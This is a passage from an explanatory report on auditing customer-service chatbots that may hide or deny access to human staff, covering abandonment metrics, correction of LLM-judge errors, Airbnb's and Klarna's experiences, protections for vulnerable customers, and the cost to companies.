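A low number of requests for a person can mean that customers are leaving without asking. Many might do so under design B, the hypothetical design that hid the option to reach a person. At T-Tech, about 12% of customers asked for a person under both the old chatbot and the new agent. That figure isn't a standard for other companies, but a service with almost no requests deserves a closer look.

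### Whether a person answered

A request counts as honoured only if a member of staff and the customer exchange messages or speak. Waiting time starts at the first request, even if the customer has to ask again or start a new session.

The calculation has to include customers who gave up, as in a sludge audit. If 60 of 100 customers who ask for a person get one after four minutes and the other 40 leave, "60% reached a person within five minutes of asking" describes the service better than an average wait of four minutes.

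Companies often don't know that a customer has left a text queue. In *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) studied customers who wrote while waiting for staff and then sent nothing more. Some had received an answer, while others had left before anyone replied. These ambiguous cases made up 3% to 70% of conversations at 17 companies, with an average of 22%. The researchers believe that all companies count them as served.

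At one US telecommunications company, 5.1% of customers visibly abandoned the queue, and it was unclear whether another 24.4% had left. The researchers labelled 650 of the unclear conversations by hand and trained software to sort the rest. Including the customers the software identified as having left raised the abandonment rate to 17.7%.

That rate is probably slightly too high. The software caught 85% of the customers who had left but also misclassified 24% of those who had received service. Correcting for both errors, with a formula explained below, lowers the rate to about 16%. The hand-labelled sample implies about 17%. By either estimate, more than three times as many customers had left as the company's records showed. Those queues had only human staff, but a chatbot that transfers customers to a text queue can have the same problem.

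*Detecting Egregious Conversations* points out that turning down a request for a person can be reasonable when no staff are available. The auditor can test whether a shortage explains failed requests by comparing them with staff schedules and idle time. If requests fail just as often when staff are free, a shortage isn't the cause.

Session timeouts can also hide failed requests. Castellanos, Daw and colleagues (2024) explain that a company wastes capacity if it waits too long to close inactive chats, but cuts off customers who are still there if it closes them too soon. A customer who is cut off and starts again may look like a new contact who has never asked for a person. Linking sessions from the same customer fixes this.

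### Following customers to other channels

Suppose that 140 of the 280 customers who gave up under design B phone the company within a week. A count limited to the chat channel would show no repeat contacts, but linking the chat and phone records would show that 140 of the 880 contained customers, or 16%, came back.

Auditors can link contacts by account, order or phone number, and check that they concern the same problem. Shared phone numbers create false links, and anonymous chats can't be linked, so auditors should report how many contacts they couldn't link. They should also count complaints to regulators and disputed card payments.

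The repeat rate needs a comparison, because customers also return after good service. For each type of problem, the auditor can compare the rate among contained customers with the rate among those who reached staff. Staff probably receive harder cases, which would tend to raise their repeat rate, so a higher rate among contained customers is a stronger warning than the difference alone suggests. A low rate proves little if the company has made every channel hard to reach.

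### Judging a sample of contained conversations

Design B left 280 of its 880 contained contacts unresolved, or 32%. If an auditor draws 200 contained conversations at random from a large log with the same proportions, about 64 should be unresolved. The 95% interval is

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ sample size)

which gives roughly 25% to 38%. Under design A, which let customers ask for a person at any point, 100 of the 700 contained contacts were unresolved. The expected share is 14%, or about 29 conversations out of 200, with an interval of roughly 9% to 19%. A sample of 200 from each is therefore enough to tell the designs apart. Smaller differences need much larger samples: to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 18%, the auditor would need about 1,300 conversations from each design.

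The auditor, not the company, should draw the sample. Reviewers also need account records to check that promised refunds arrived. If 64 of the 200 conversations are clearly unresolved and reviewers can't tell whether another 20 were resolved, the unresolved rate should be reported as a range from 32% to 42%, before allowing for sampling error.

Reviewers need to agree in advance on what counts as success. In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) judged an Amazon assistant for employees by a strict rule under which one bad reply made the whole request a failure, even if the employee eventually got the answer. By that rule, 78% of requests succeeded, but only 66% of those that took more than one exchange. A suppression audit would do better to measure whether the customer's problem was solved in the end, because the strict rule would count some solved problems as failures.

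Two reviewers catch more defects than one. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people looked for defects in 80 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. They agreed on 72 conversations, but one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. Most of the eight disagreements were over real defects that one reviewer had missed.

Even an accurate count doesn't prove that requests for a person are being suppressed, because a weak chatbot can leave problems unsolved even when staff are easy to reach. The auditor should check how many of the 64 customers asked for a person, or looked for a way to ask, before they left.

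### Letting software judge the conversations

A language model can read every conversation, but its mistakes may be large enough to hide the difference between designs A and B. Two rates describe them. Sensitivity is the share of unresolved contacts that the judge correctly flags, and specificity is the share of resolved contacts that it correctly leaves alone. If the auditor knows both, the formula set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) corrects the result:

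true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 32% of contained contacts under design B and 20% under design A. The figure for design B is right only because the judge's false positives and false negatives happen to cancel out. The figure for design A is too high, which shrinks the gap between the designs from 17.5 percentage points to about 12. The formula recovers the true shares of 32% for design B and 14% for design A.

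The judge's error rates may also differ between groups, so *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects each group separately. Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures under design A, where customers complain and ask for staff, but only 40% under design B, where they leave quietly. If 25% of contacts fail under A and 50% under B, the judge would flag about 20% under both designs, and the results would not show the suppression.

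To estimate these error rates, people must label a random set of conversations from each design. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. At 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a one-point error in the flagged share moves the corrected share by more than three points.

No formula can correct the results of an automated check that never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, an ordering agent's automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Across the project, the check was especially poor at catching problems that developed over several messages, and it caught almost none of the escalation problems that followed a customer saying "nevermind".

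The language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had no category for most of these problems, and the scores didn't affect the final verdict. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues used difficult, computer-generated conversations, so the defect rate is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. An auditor should still ask for the model's written notes as well as its verdicts.

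A company can also choose the LLM judge and prompt that give it the best scores. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that scores differ systematically between models and between prompts. Close agreement with human labels isn't enough to show that a judge is reliable. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested judges on descriptions of computer code, found that pooling the labels of people who disagree can make a judge look as good as a human reviewer when it isn't.

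### Separating the need for a person from the handover

*SCOPE* shows how software can judge an escalation in two parts. One question, put to a small language model with the whole conversation, is whether escalation was warranted. The other, put to it with only the agent's final reply, is whether the agent escalated. A few lines of code then compare the answers. The test set had 286 conversations, spread almost evenly over the four possible combinations:

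| | Agent escalated | Agent did not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalation warranted** | 74, correct | 69, missed |
| **Escalation not warranted** | 70, unnecessary | 73, correct |

With three different models, the method was right 82%, 89% and 95% of the time. The same models managed 56%, 66% and 69% when they had to answer the whole question at once. (A rival method that searches for a good sequence of steps did slightly better with the two weaker models.)

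*SCOPE*'s final output records only whether the agent acted correctly, so it does not distinguish missed escalations from unnecessary ones. An auditor looking for suppression should count the missed escalations separately.

Missed escalations are probably much rarer in real logs than in this test, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations contain a missed escalation, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 45 real cases and 95 false ones, so someone has to read the flagged conversations before accusing the company.

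Under *SCOPE*'s policy, a transfer is "warranted" if the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times, not counting messages that add important new information. In one example, a customer asks three times for a refund on a blender that never came, but the policy doesn't call for a person because the second message adds that the courier has marked the parcel as delivered. The policy also treats a transfer as a mistake if the only reason for it is that the customer asked once for a person. An auditor should add explicit requests to the definition, or software like this will count ignoring them as correct.

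### Asking the customers who left

A survey can reach customers who never asked for a person because they saw no way to do so. It needs only two questions, "Was your problem solved?" and "Did you want to speak to a person?" The auditor should wait a few days before asking, so that customers know whether the refund or parcel arrived.

A survey can be misleading if customers who gave up reply at a different rate from those the chatbot helped. Under design B, the true share of unsolved problems is 32%. If 30% of the customers who gave up reply, but only 10% of those the chatbot helped, the survey would show 58%. If those reply rates are 5% and 20% instead, it would show 10%. Phoning a random sample of people who didn't reply gives some idea of the bias.

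Feedback buttons are a poor substitute. Employees using Amazon's assistant gave negative feedback in only 0.9% of single-exchange sessions and 2.65% of longer ones, although Piskala and colleagues judged that 22% of requests had failed. Their strict rule for judging failure explains part of the gap, but many people who get a bad answer evidently don't report it.

### Offering a random group a person at once

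The most convincing check is an experiment. From the first message, the company shows a random group of customers a working button for reaching staff, while everyone else gets the usual design. If the usual design is B and the button has the same effect as design A, 30% of the random group will reach staff, compared with 12% of the others.

That difference alone doesn't show suppression, since some people prefer staff even when the chatbot could help them. The number of problems solved is more informative. If the extra customers simply preferred staff, about as many problems would be solved in each group. In the example, the share of problems solved rises from 71% to 87%, which means the usual design was keeping people from help they needed. About 100 customers per group would probably be enough to detect a gap that large, but detecting a three-point gap would take about 3,500 per group.

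The comparison must include everyone in each group, whether or not they used the button. Both groups also need the same staffing, or a long queue could make the button look useless. An outside auditor can't run this experiment from logs alone, but many companies already test design changes on random groups of customers. The auditor can ask for those results and look for changes that raised containment but led to fewer successful requests.

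### What Airbnb's test shows

Airbnb ran such a test when it replaced its support assistant, though neither group got an immediate human option. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the old assistant as a single language model that decided what to do and wrote the reply. The new system uses one model to make the decisions, including whether to escalate, and another to write the reply.

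The test had 1,328 users on the old system and 1,346 on the new one.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Replies routing the user to a person after a request | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Replies offering to connect the user to a person | 9.56% | 2.49% |
| Handoffs to a person | 8.56% | 8.20% |

The first two rows are shares of all conversation turns. Replies that route users to staff after a request fell by 45%, which could indicate suppression. Zhao and colleagues reject that reading because they conclude that the new system transfers about as many people as before, although its replies mention escalation less.

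When Airbnb ran past requests through its old and new systems, the new one escalated nearly all the cases that the old one had routed to staff after a user asked for a person. Separate software sends safety cases to staff whatever the assistant decides, and users can ask for a person at any turn. Reviewers found no significant increase in several types of risky reply.

This makes wholesale suppression unlikely, but the handoff figures are too imprecise to rule out a smaller problem. If they are shares of users, a rough calculation puts the change between a fall of 2.5 percentage points and a rise of 1.7. According to the paper's appendix, handoffs requested by users held steady, but that claim relies on the general handoff rate. If that rate includes transfers triggered by safety rules, an increase in those transfers could offset a drop in successful requests.

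Airbnb also reports that the new system's escalation decisions were correct in 97.3% of about 1,000 replayed turns, compared with 96.3% for the old one. Such scores are easy to reach when few turns need a person. If 5% of turns needed one, a system that never escalated would score 95%. Human reviewers of the new system listed missed escalation triggers among its most common errors.

Over a longer period, with about 139,000 sessions in each group, escalations did fall, by 1.68 points in English and 1.77 in French and Spanish. That measure combines transfers with offers of a transfer, so fewer offers might explain the whole fall. The share of sessions in which users solved the problem themselves rose by almost the same amount. If "solved" only means that the user wasn't handed over to a person, that rise is largely the fall in escalations measured another way.

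The number of users who asked for a person is missing. If the new system honours requests as reliably as the old one, the fall from 5.60% to 3.08% must mean that users asked less often. Better answers may be the reason. Users may also have asked less because the assistant had stopped offering to connect them to a person, especially if Airbnb counts accepting an offer as a request.

Airbnb could test its interpretation by finding every request for a person in both groups and comparing the share that led to one, how long that took and how many times users had to ask. If 5% of the 139,000 sessions contained a request, each group would have about 7,000, enough to measure the difference in the share honoured to within one or two percentage points. Airbnb could also link sessions to later phone calls and survey users who left, which would help show whether those who stopped asking had got what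 they needed.

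## Testing the service on elderly, disabled and vulnerable customers

An average across all users, like those in Airbnb's test, can stay steady while one group loses access to staff. Customers who find it hardest to keep trying to reach a person are most at risk, and each one who gives up raises the containment rate.

### How an average hides the harm

In this invented example, 1,000 customers use a chatbot that solves 60% of problems, at the same rate for two groups. The first group is 800 persistent customers, and 20% of those whose problems it doesn't solve give up. The second is 200 customers who struggle to persist, perhaps because of illness or a language barrier, and 70% of those whose problems it doesn't solve give up. Staff solve every problem that reaches them.

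| | Persistent customers | Customers who struggle to persist | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chatbot solves the problem | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Customer gives up | 64 | 56 | 120 |
| Customer reaches staff | 256 | 24 | 280 |
| Containment rate | 68% | 88% | 72% |
| Problems left unsolved | 8% | 28% | 12% |

A manager who compared the two groups on containment alone would conclude that the chatbot worked better for the second group. Even if it solved only 40% of that group's problems, the group's containment rate would be 82%, well above the first group's 68%, because the rate would include the 42% of problems that went unsolved.

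Suppose the company adds another menu before the queue, and the share of customers who give up after a failure rises to 25% in the first group and 90% in the second. Overall containment rises from 72% to 75%. Half of the extra contained contacts come from the second group, which makes up only a fifth of customers.

People who can't use the channel at all don't appear in the table, because containment counts only contacts that someone managed to begin.

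### Older people and people who are offline

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to about 74 million people, including 11 million who receive disability payments, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. Its national helpline received about 94 million calls in fiscal 2025. The agency's Office of the Inspector General found that automation handled 37% of them and staff handled 35%. The rest ended without service, in some cases because the agency never made a promised callback.

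The agency knows little about how well automation served its callers. Only people who spoke to staff could take the survey after the call, so the share of respondents who said the first contact had resolved their issue (87%) doesn't measure how well the phone bot worked. The agency collects feedback on automated service through its website, which people who are offline can't use.

Its main measure of waiting is also hard to interpret. The average speed of answer was 15 minutes over the year, but anyone who accepted the first offer of a callback counted as waiting zero minutes. Callbacks made up about 72% of the calls that staff handled, and callers waited 109 minutes for them on average. Including those waits raises the average to roughly 93 minutes. A callback is easier than holding for some people, but not for someone who shares a phone or needs a relative's help with the call.

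The auditors nevertheless found that the agency's published figures were accurate and that service had improved. The average wait for people who stayed on hold fell from 51 minutes in October 2024 to 19 minutes in September 2025. The audit doesn't break these figures down by age or disability, so it can't show whether every group benefited.

John McGing, a former Social Security employee, phoned the agency on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments. The bot gave him canned answers to other questions and did not respond to his key presses, and he reached a person only after it seemed to malfunction. A caller who knew less about the agency might have hung up before then.

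Savin, Freitag and Borus (2026), in *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, interviewed 52 advocates from 32 nonprofits, which together help more than 8,000 people a year with disability benefits. The Social Security Administration had moved services online, expanded automation on its phone lines and begun sending calls to field offices other than the ones people had dialled, where staff often couldn't help. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026), the consequences the study describes for people waiting for benefits include worsening health, homelessness and death. The study is good evidence of how people lose access, but it can't show how often this happens, because advocates mostly see cases that have gone wrong, or how much of the harm comes from automation, because the agency also cut its staff heavily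 that year.

### Blind, deaf and speech-impaired customers

Blind customers may use a screen reader, which turns on-screen text into speech or braille. In a survey of more than 1,500 screen-reader users by the accessibility organisation WebAIM, which closed in January 2024, the most troublesome feature of websites was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Respondents also complained about screens that change unexpectedly, as a chat window may do whenever a message arrives.

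Deaf callers often use a relay service, in which an operator converts speech into text or sign language and back again. This takes time, so a phone menu can hang up before the caller has received the options and replied. Senator Elizabeth Warren told KFF Health News that Social Security's phone bot made help "near impossible" to get for someone who needs a sign-language interpreter. Warren is a critic of the agency and gave no figures, but a tester could check the claim with a few calls.

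The evidence on speech impairments is firmer. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), Lea, Huang and colleagues at Apple recorded 91 people who stutter as they dictated text and gave commands to a voice assistant. The speech recogniser got about one word in four wrong (a word error rate of 25.4%) and often cut people off in mid-sentence. Technical changes lowered the error rate to 9.9% and reduced cut-offs by 79%. A company whose phone menu fails these callers may therefore be able to fix much of the problem without hiring anyone.

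### People with cognitive disabilities

Someone using a phone menu has to remember each option and its number while listening to the rest. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web accessibility standards, advises designers to let people bypass such menus. Its guidance, *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2021), also recommends making human help easy to find.

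The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has measured how many people struggle with phone service. It recognises four causes of vulnerability: poor health, negative life events such as bereavement, low financial resilience, and low capability, such as poor confidence with money. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) reports the share of adults who found phone service confusing and difficult because of a health condition:

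| Causes of vulnerability that apply | Share who found phone service difficult |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One | 7% |
| Two | 16% |
| All four | At least 51% |

The definition explains part of this pattern, because everyone in the last group has poor health and is bound to report more health-related difficulties than people in the first. The figures cover physical and mental illness as well as cognitive disability. But 51% is high even for people in poor health, which suggests that problems people can manage separately can make a phone call very hard when combined.

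### Speakers of other languages and dialects

Speech recognition works better for some speakers than for others, and every misheard answer may lead to another request to rephrase. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognition has improved since then, so a company should measure the gap in its own software rather than assume it is the same.

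Text chatbots avoid problems with accents but can still fail people who write in another language. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an estimate that only 29% of businesses had successfully deployed multilingual bots. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) states that chatbots fail more often for customers with limited English, but it gives no failure rates.

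### People in debt, bereavement or crisis

The CFPB based much of that report on complaints from the public. A debt collector had sent one person a notice about a debt they said they didn't owe. The phone menu asked for account details, and the chatbot kept telling them to log in, but they had no account. Another person had a credit-card payment due that day and couldn't get past the virtual assistant to pay it. They expected a late fee and damage to their credit record.

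The CFPB calls these "doom loops". Complaints can't show how common they are, and the chatbots involved were older than today's AI agents. The cases do show that a delay can harm a customer in debt far more than the time lost on the phone does.

Bereaved relatives often need something that the standard process doesn't allow. The FCA examined how seven banks and building societies treated bereaved relatives and people acting under a power of attorney, which lets one person manage another's affairs. Some firms followed their procedures rigidly even when the person was acutely distressed. One required a customer who couldn't get to a branch to prove their identity there. The FCA warned that such inflexibility could leave people without access to bank accounts and vital funds.

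These were failures by human staff, so reaching a person isn't enough if that person must follow the same script as the software. Some firms did better by sending every bereavement case to a specialist team. Others removed or relaxed call-length targets for calls with vulnerable customers.

### Customers whom automation helps

The FCA's figures on phone service also support offering alternatives to the phone. A customer who finds calls confusing may do better with a chatbot whose answers they can reread. An anxious customer may prefer typing to talking, and a deaf customer can use text chat without a relay operator.

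Social Security's automated services are generally available around the clock, but its phone staff work from 8 am to 7 pm on weekdays. Someone who works day shifts can ask the bot for a benefit letter at midnight. Callbacks work poorly for that person because the system stops calling after three unanswered attempts, and the agency cancels any callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day.

Automation can also shorten the wait for people who need only a simple answer. AARP, which represents older Americans, notes that callers with common questions can in theory skip the queue, and those with complicated questions can try saying "agent". About 1.6 million of the helpline's 5.1 million calls in September 2025 went through automation. If most of those callers got what they needed, removing the bot would have made other callers wait longer.

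Removing automation would therefore hurt some elderly, disabled and vulnerable customers. Offering a choice of channels, with a person available in each, is a stronger remedy. In the FCA's 2024 survey, 61% of vulnerable customers felt they had suitable ways to contact their financial provider, compared with 72% of others. People with health conditions praised firms that offered sign-language video calls or improved apps, and people who were offline praised home visits and letters.

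### Disability and accessibility law

PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that some places are introducing a general right to reach a human, but disabled customers already have more specific protections.

In the United States, regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act require businesses open to the public to communicate effectively with disabled people. The regulations explicitly cover automated phone menus, which must work in real time for people using text telephones or relay services. Staff must also answer relay calls as they would any other call. A menu that times out before a relay operator can respond is therefore a legal risk. Federal agencies such as the Social Security Administration have similar duties under the Rehabilitation Act.

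The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to services including consumer banking, online shopping and telecoms. Help desks and call centres for these services must provide information about the services' accessibility in accessible forms. The act exempts service providers with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

Neither law gives every customer the right to speak to a person. A fully automated service could comply if disabled customers could use it as effectively as anyone else, but a company may find it easier to provide a person for many problems.

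### The UK's Consumer Duty

The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, goes further because it judges firms by what happens to their customers. Firms must design support that meets the needs of vulnerable customers and doesn't put unreasonable barriers in their way. They must also monitor outcomes, identify groups that aren't getting good outcomes and find out why. A firm that reported only its average containment rate would struggle to show that it had met these requirements.

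In its more detailed guidance on vulnerable customers, from February 2021, the FCA asks firms to offer several channels where possible and to make it easy for people to disclose what they need. The FCA has decided to leave the guidance unchanged, according to its *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*.

Only 29% of the 725 firms the FCA surveyed said they had tested how a product or service affected vulnerable customers. The FCA also looked closely at how 29 firms monitored outcomes. Most couldn't show that they did so effectively for vulnerable customers, and some relied on data that was easy to collect, such as call metrics. After a later survey of 38 firms, the FCA still saw room for improvement in how they identified these customers, as Panayi reports in *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review*.

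### What became of the CFPB's chatbot report

The CFPB's 2023 report warned that banks could break existing law if a chatbot gave wrong information or failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a charge. But the report created no new duties and, according to a note in it, doesn't interpret any regulation.

Under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025 and announced in the same Federal Register notice (2025) that it would cut enforcement back to what statutes require. Its chatbot report is on neither the withdrawn nor the active list in the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026. The report is still a useful account of how bank chatbots fail, but banks have less reason to fear the CFPB.

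Two other changes matter more in practice. The same notice withdrew an opinion on how large banks should handle customers' requests for account information, although the statute still requires the banks to respond in a timely manner. According to the tracker, the CFPB also dropped its lawsuit accusing Comerica's vendors of cutting off benefit recipients' calls in April 2025. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still act.

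The public will also see less of the evidence, because the CFPB will no longer publish consumers' accounts of their complaints, which it considers one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). The accounts are one-sided, but the 2023 report used them to find doom loops that no bank had disclosed.

### A test plan

A company can find most of these barriers by asking people who face them to test the service. The testers should use their own phones, computers and assistive technology, and the company should pay them for their time.

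| Whom to recruit | What to look for |
|---|---|
| People who are offline | Menus that send callers to a website or require a code by text message |
| Screen-reader users | Buttons for reaching staff that the screen reader can't find, or messages it doesn't read out |
| Deaf people | Timeouts during relay calls, or chats that hand over only to a phone line |
| People with speech impairments | Menus that cut callers off or keep asking them to repeat themselves |
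| People with memory or learning disabilities | Long lists of options, or sessions that expire while the customer is reading |
| People with limited English or a range of accents | Repeated misrecognition, or a handover to staff with no interpreter |
| People who have been through debt or bereavement | Demands for a dead customer's login, or no quick route for urgent cases |

People in the middle of a crisis shouldn't have to take part in a test. People who have been through a crisis can act it out with a dummy account instead, and auditors can review real cases afterwards.

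Each tester tries three tasks: one the chatbot should be able to finish, such as tracking a parcel; one that needs judgement, such as disputing a charge; and one urgent task, such as reporting a stolen card. A comparison group, made up of people without these needs, tries the same tasks at the same times of day.

The company should record these results for each task:

- **Completion:** whether the tester solved the problem, and whether they needed a friend or relative to do it
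- **Access to a person:** the share who reached someone able to help within, say, 15 minutes of first trying
- **Total time:** every minute from the first attempt, including failed calls and the wait for a callback
- **Usable help:** whether the tester and the member of staff could understand each other

Five or six testers per group are enough to find many of the obvious dead ends, which the company should fix before running a larger test. It needs about 60 people per group to detect a gap as wide as the one in the invented example, where 8% of problems went unsolved in one group and 28% in the other. Even if all 60 people in a group succeed, the true failure rate for that group could be as high as 5%.

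Live data can supplement the test but can't replace it. In the FCA's research, only four in ten vulnerable consumers had told any of their financial providers about their circumstances, so a report on customers whose accounts are flagged as vulnerable would miss most vulnerable customers. Companies can also compare results by chosen language, use of a relay service and how often the speech recogniser failed.

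The final report should give every result separately for each group, with the number of testers in that group. Some testers should have more than one need, such as a deaf customer with limited English. A service may handle each need well separately and still fail someone who has both, for instance by offering an interpreter only over the phone.

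## Estimating what blocked customers cost the company

In the earlier comparison, hiding the option to ask for a person (design B) paid off only if each extra unsolved problem cost the company less than $8.89. That cost includes lost business, repeat calls, complaints and disputed payments. Opinion surveys suggest it is far higher than $8.89, but the scarcer evidence of what customers do points to a smaller effect.

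### What customers say in surveys

The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a bill on access to human staff, that these chatbots have spread and "everybody hates them". The committee quotes two surveys. In one, the left-leaning polling organisation Data for Progress found that 70% of Americans find it frustrating to deal with an automated phone system instead of live staff. The executive Ori Faran described the other, his own company's survey of 594 consumers, in Forbes in 2024.

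*Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports the results of a newer poll of 1,001 US adults, commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service.

| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Automated phone systems compared with live staff | 70% find the automated system frustrating |
| Faran's company | Waiting for a person or starting at once with an AI assistant | 81% would wait at least a minute for a person |
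| Parloa | The worst part of customer service | 25.9% chose a bot that doesn't understand them, 22.8% chose long hold times |
| Parloa | Trust in AI to handle complex requests | 13.6% trust it, 30.4% have no trust at all |
| Parloa | A system that resolves nine issues in ten | 85% would be very or somewhat likely to accept it |

Data for Progress doesn't sell chatbots, so its poll is the most independent of the three. But the result doesn't account for how long people would have to wait for live staff, and Faran's survey shows how much that matters. Of the 81% who would wait at least a minute, 12% would wait more than five minutes and another 16% would wait 11 minutes or longer. Taken literally, these figures mean that about 23% of all respondents would wait more than five minutes for a person, and 13% would wait at least 11. Most customers of a company with a ten-minute queue could therefore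 prefer the chatbot, even though four in five say they would rather have a person.

These are only statements about waiting, and someone with a frozen bank account may stay on hold for an hour. But Kagan and colleagues found in experiments that part of the preference for human agents persists when waiting has real consequences.

Complaints about bad bots and long holds are roughly tied in Parloa's survey. The gap between them is 3.1 points, and with 1,001 respondents the margin of error on that gap is about 4.3 points. Parloa's own press release led with the finding about holds, that a third of Americans would rather switch brands than be put on hold. Parloa has a commercial interest in both findings because it sells better bots.

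Tangermann's headline that customers are leaving is based on a poll that recorded only what people said they do or would do. More than half said they would give an automated system three minutes before walking away. Walking away from a chatbot is much easier than changing banks, and survey respondents can threaten to do either without following through.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known case of a company bringing people back into customer service. In 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees and had cut the average resolution time from 11 minutes to two, according to the Irish Examiner's *Swedish 'buy now pay later' firm Klarna says AI chatbots led to layoffs*. Klarna had already shed hundreds of jobs and expected to shed more.

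Klarna began hiring customer service staff again in May 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to speak to a human. He also told Bloomberg that Klarna had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs, according to Bussewitz (2026), *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts ...*. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". She told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the company had laid off people with valuable knowledge.

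But Klarna kept the assistant. By November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, by Siemiatkowski's count, and had saved $60 million. A spokesperson said in May 2025 that it handled two-thirds of inquiries and that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since its launch. The drop in repeat issues is better evidence than the two-minute resolution time, which would also fall if customers gave up sooner. But the repeat-issue figure comes from Klarna itself and doesn't count customers who gave up for good.

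Klarna's customer service costs have grown more slowly than its business. Customer Experience Dive reports that customer service cost Klarna $0.32 per transaction in early 2023 and $0.19 two years later. For the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported $58 million in customer service and operations costs, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier, while the value of purchases grew 18% and revenue grew 27%. At the 3.8 million transactions a day that Klarna cites, $58 million is about $0.17 per transaction. If that figure covers the same costs as the earlier per-transaction figures, Klarna has kept its savings while hiring people again.

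Klarna's customers did not leave en masse either. Klarna had 114 million active customers in the third quarter of 2025, and PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) reports 122 million a year later. This total could hide many smaller losses. It includes anyone who used Klarna in the past 12 months, so a departure can take a year to show up, and new customers mask old ones who leave. The number of shops offering Klarna grew by 54% in the year to mid-2026, which would bring in new customers whatever the service was like. Growth in active customers has also slowed from 32% a year to 7%, though nothing in Klarna's results links this to customer service.

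### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank's reversal was much smaller. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bot sorts incoming calls, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

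Within weeks the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". The workers could stay, move to another job in the bank or take redundancy.

Even by the bank's own figure, 45 jobs looks like too many. If each worker spends 30 hours a week on calls, 45 workers provide 1,350 hours, so 2,000 calls would fill their time only if the average call lasted about 40 minutes. At seven and a half minutes each, the length of a parcel-tracking call at the US Postal Service, 2,000 calls would occupy about eight people. The bot may also have shortened other calls by sending them to the right team, but it would have had to save a great deal of time to account for the rest of the jobs.

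The bank and the union could both have been right about call volumes. A bot can save staff 2,000 calls a week while other calls increase. Some of that increase may come from people the bot has failed, but nobody outside the bank can tell without a repeat-contact rate. The episode is good evidence that a company can overestimate how much work a bot removes, but it provides almost no evidence about whether customers left.

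Commonwealth Bank still pursued automation and job cuts afterwards. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* describes plans to extend an AI agent that connects customers to support. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that, by the union's count, the bank had cut more than 1,000 jobs that year by September. The bank said more than 500 of those affected had moved to other roles there. Most of the cuts Information Age describes were in technology, so they don't show that the bank has revived its call-centre plan.

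Political attention has also grown. In November 2026 the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced a two-day parliamentary hearing that was expected to focus mainly on AI and offshore job cuts, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

### How often companies bring staff back

Rehiring after AI-related cuts is common enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang", but Bussewitz says its true frequency is hard to know. Companies don't always announce a change of mind. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told her that admitting the cuts were a mistake is awkward because shareholders may have welcomed them.

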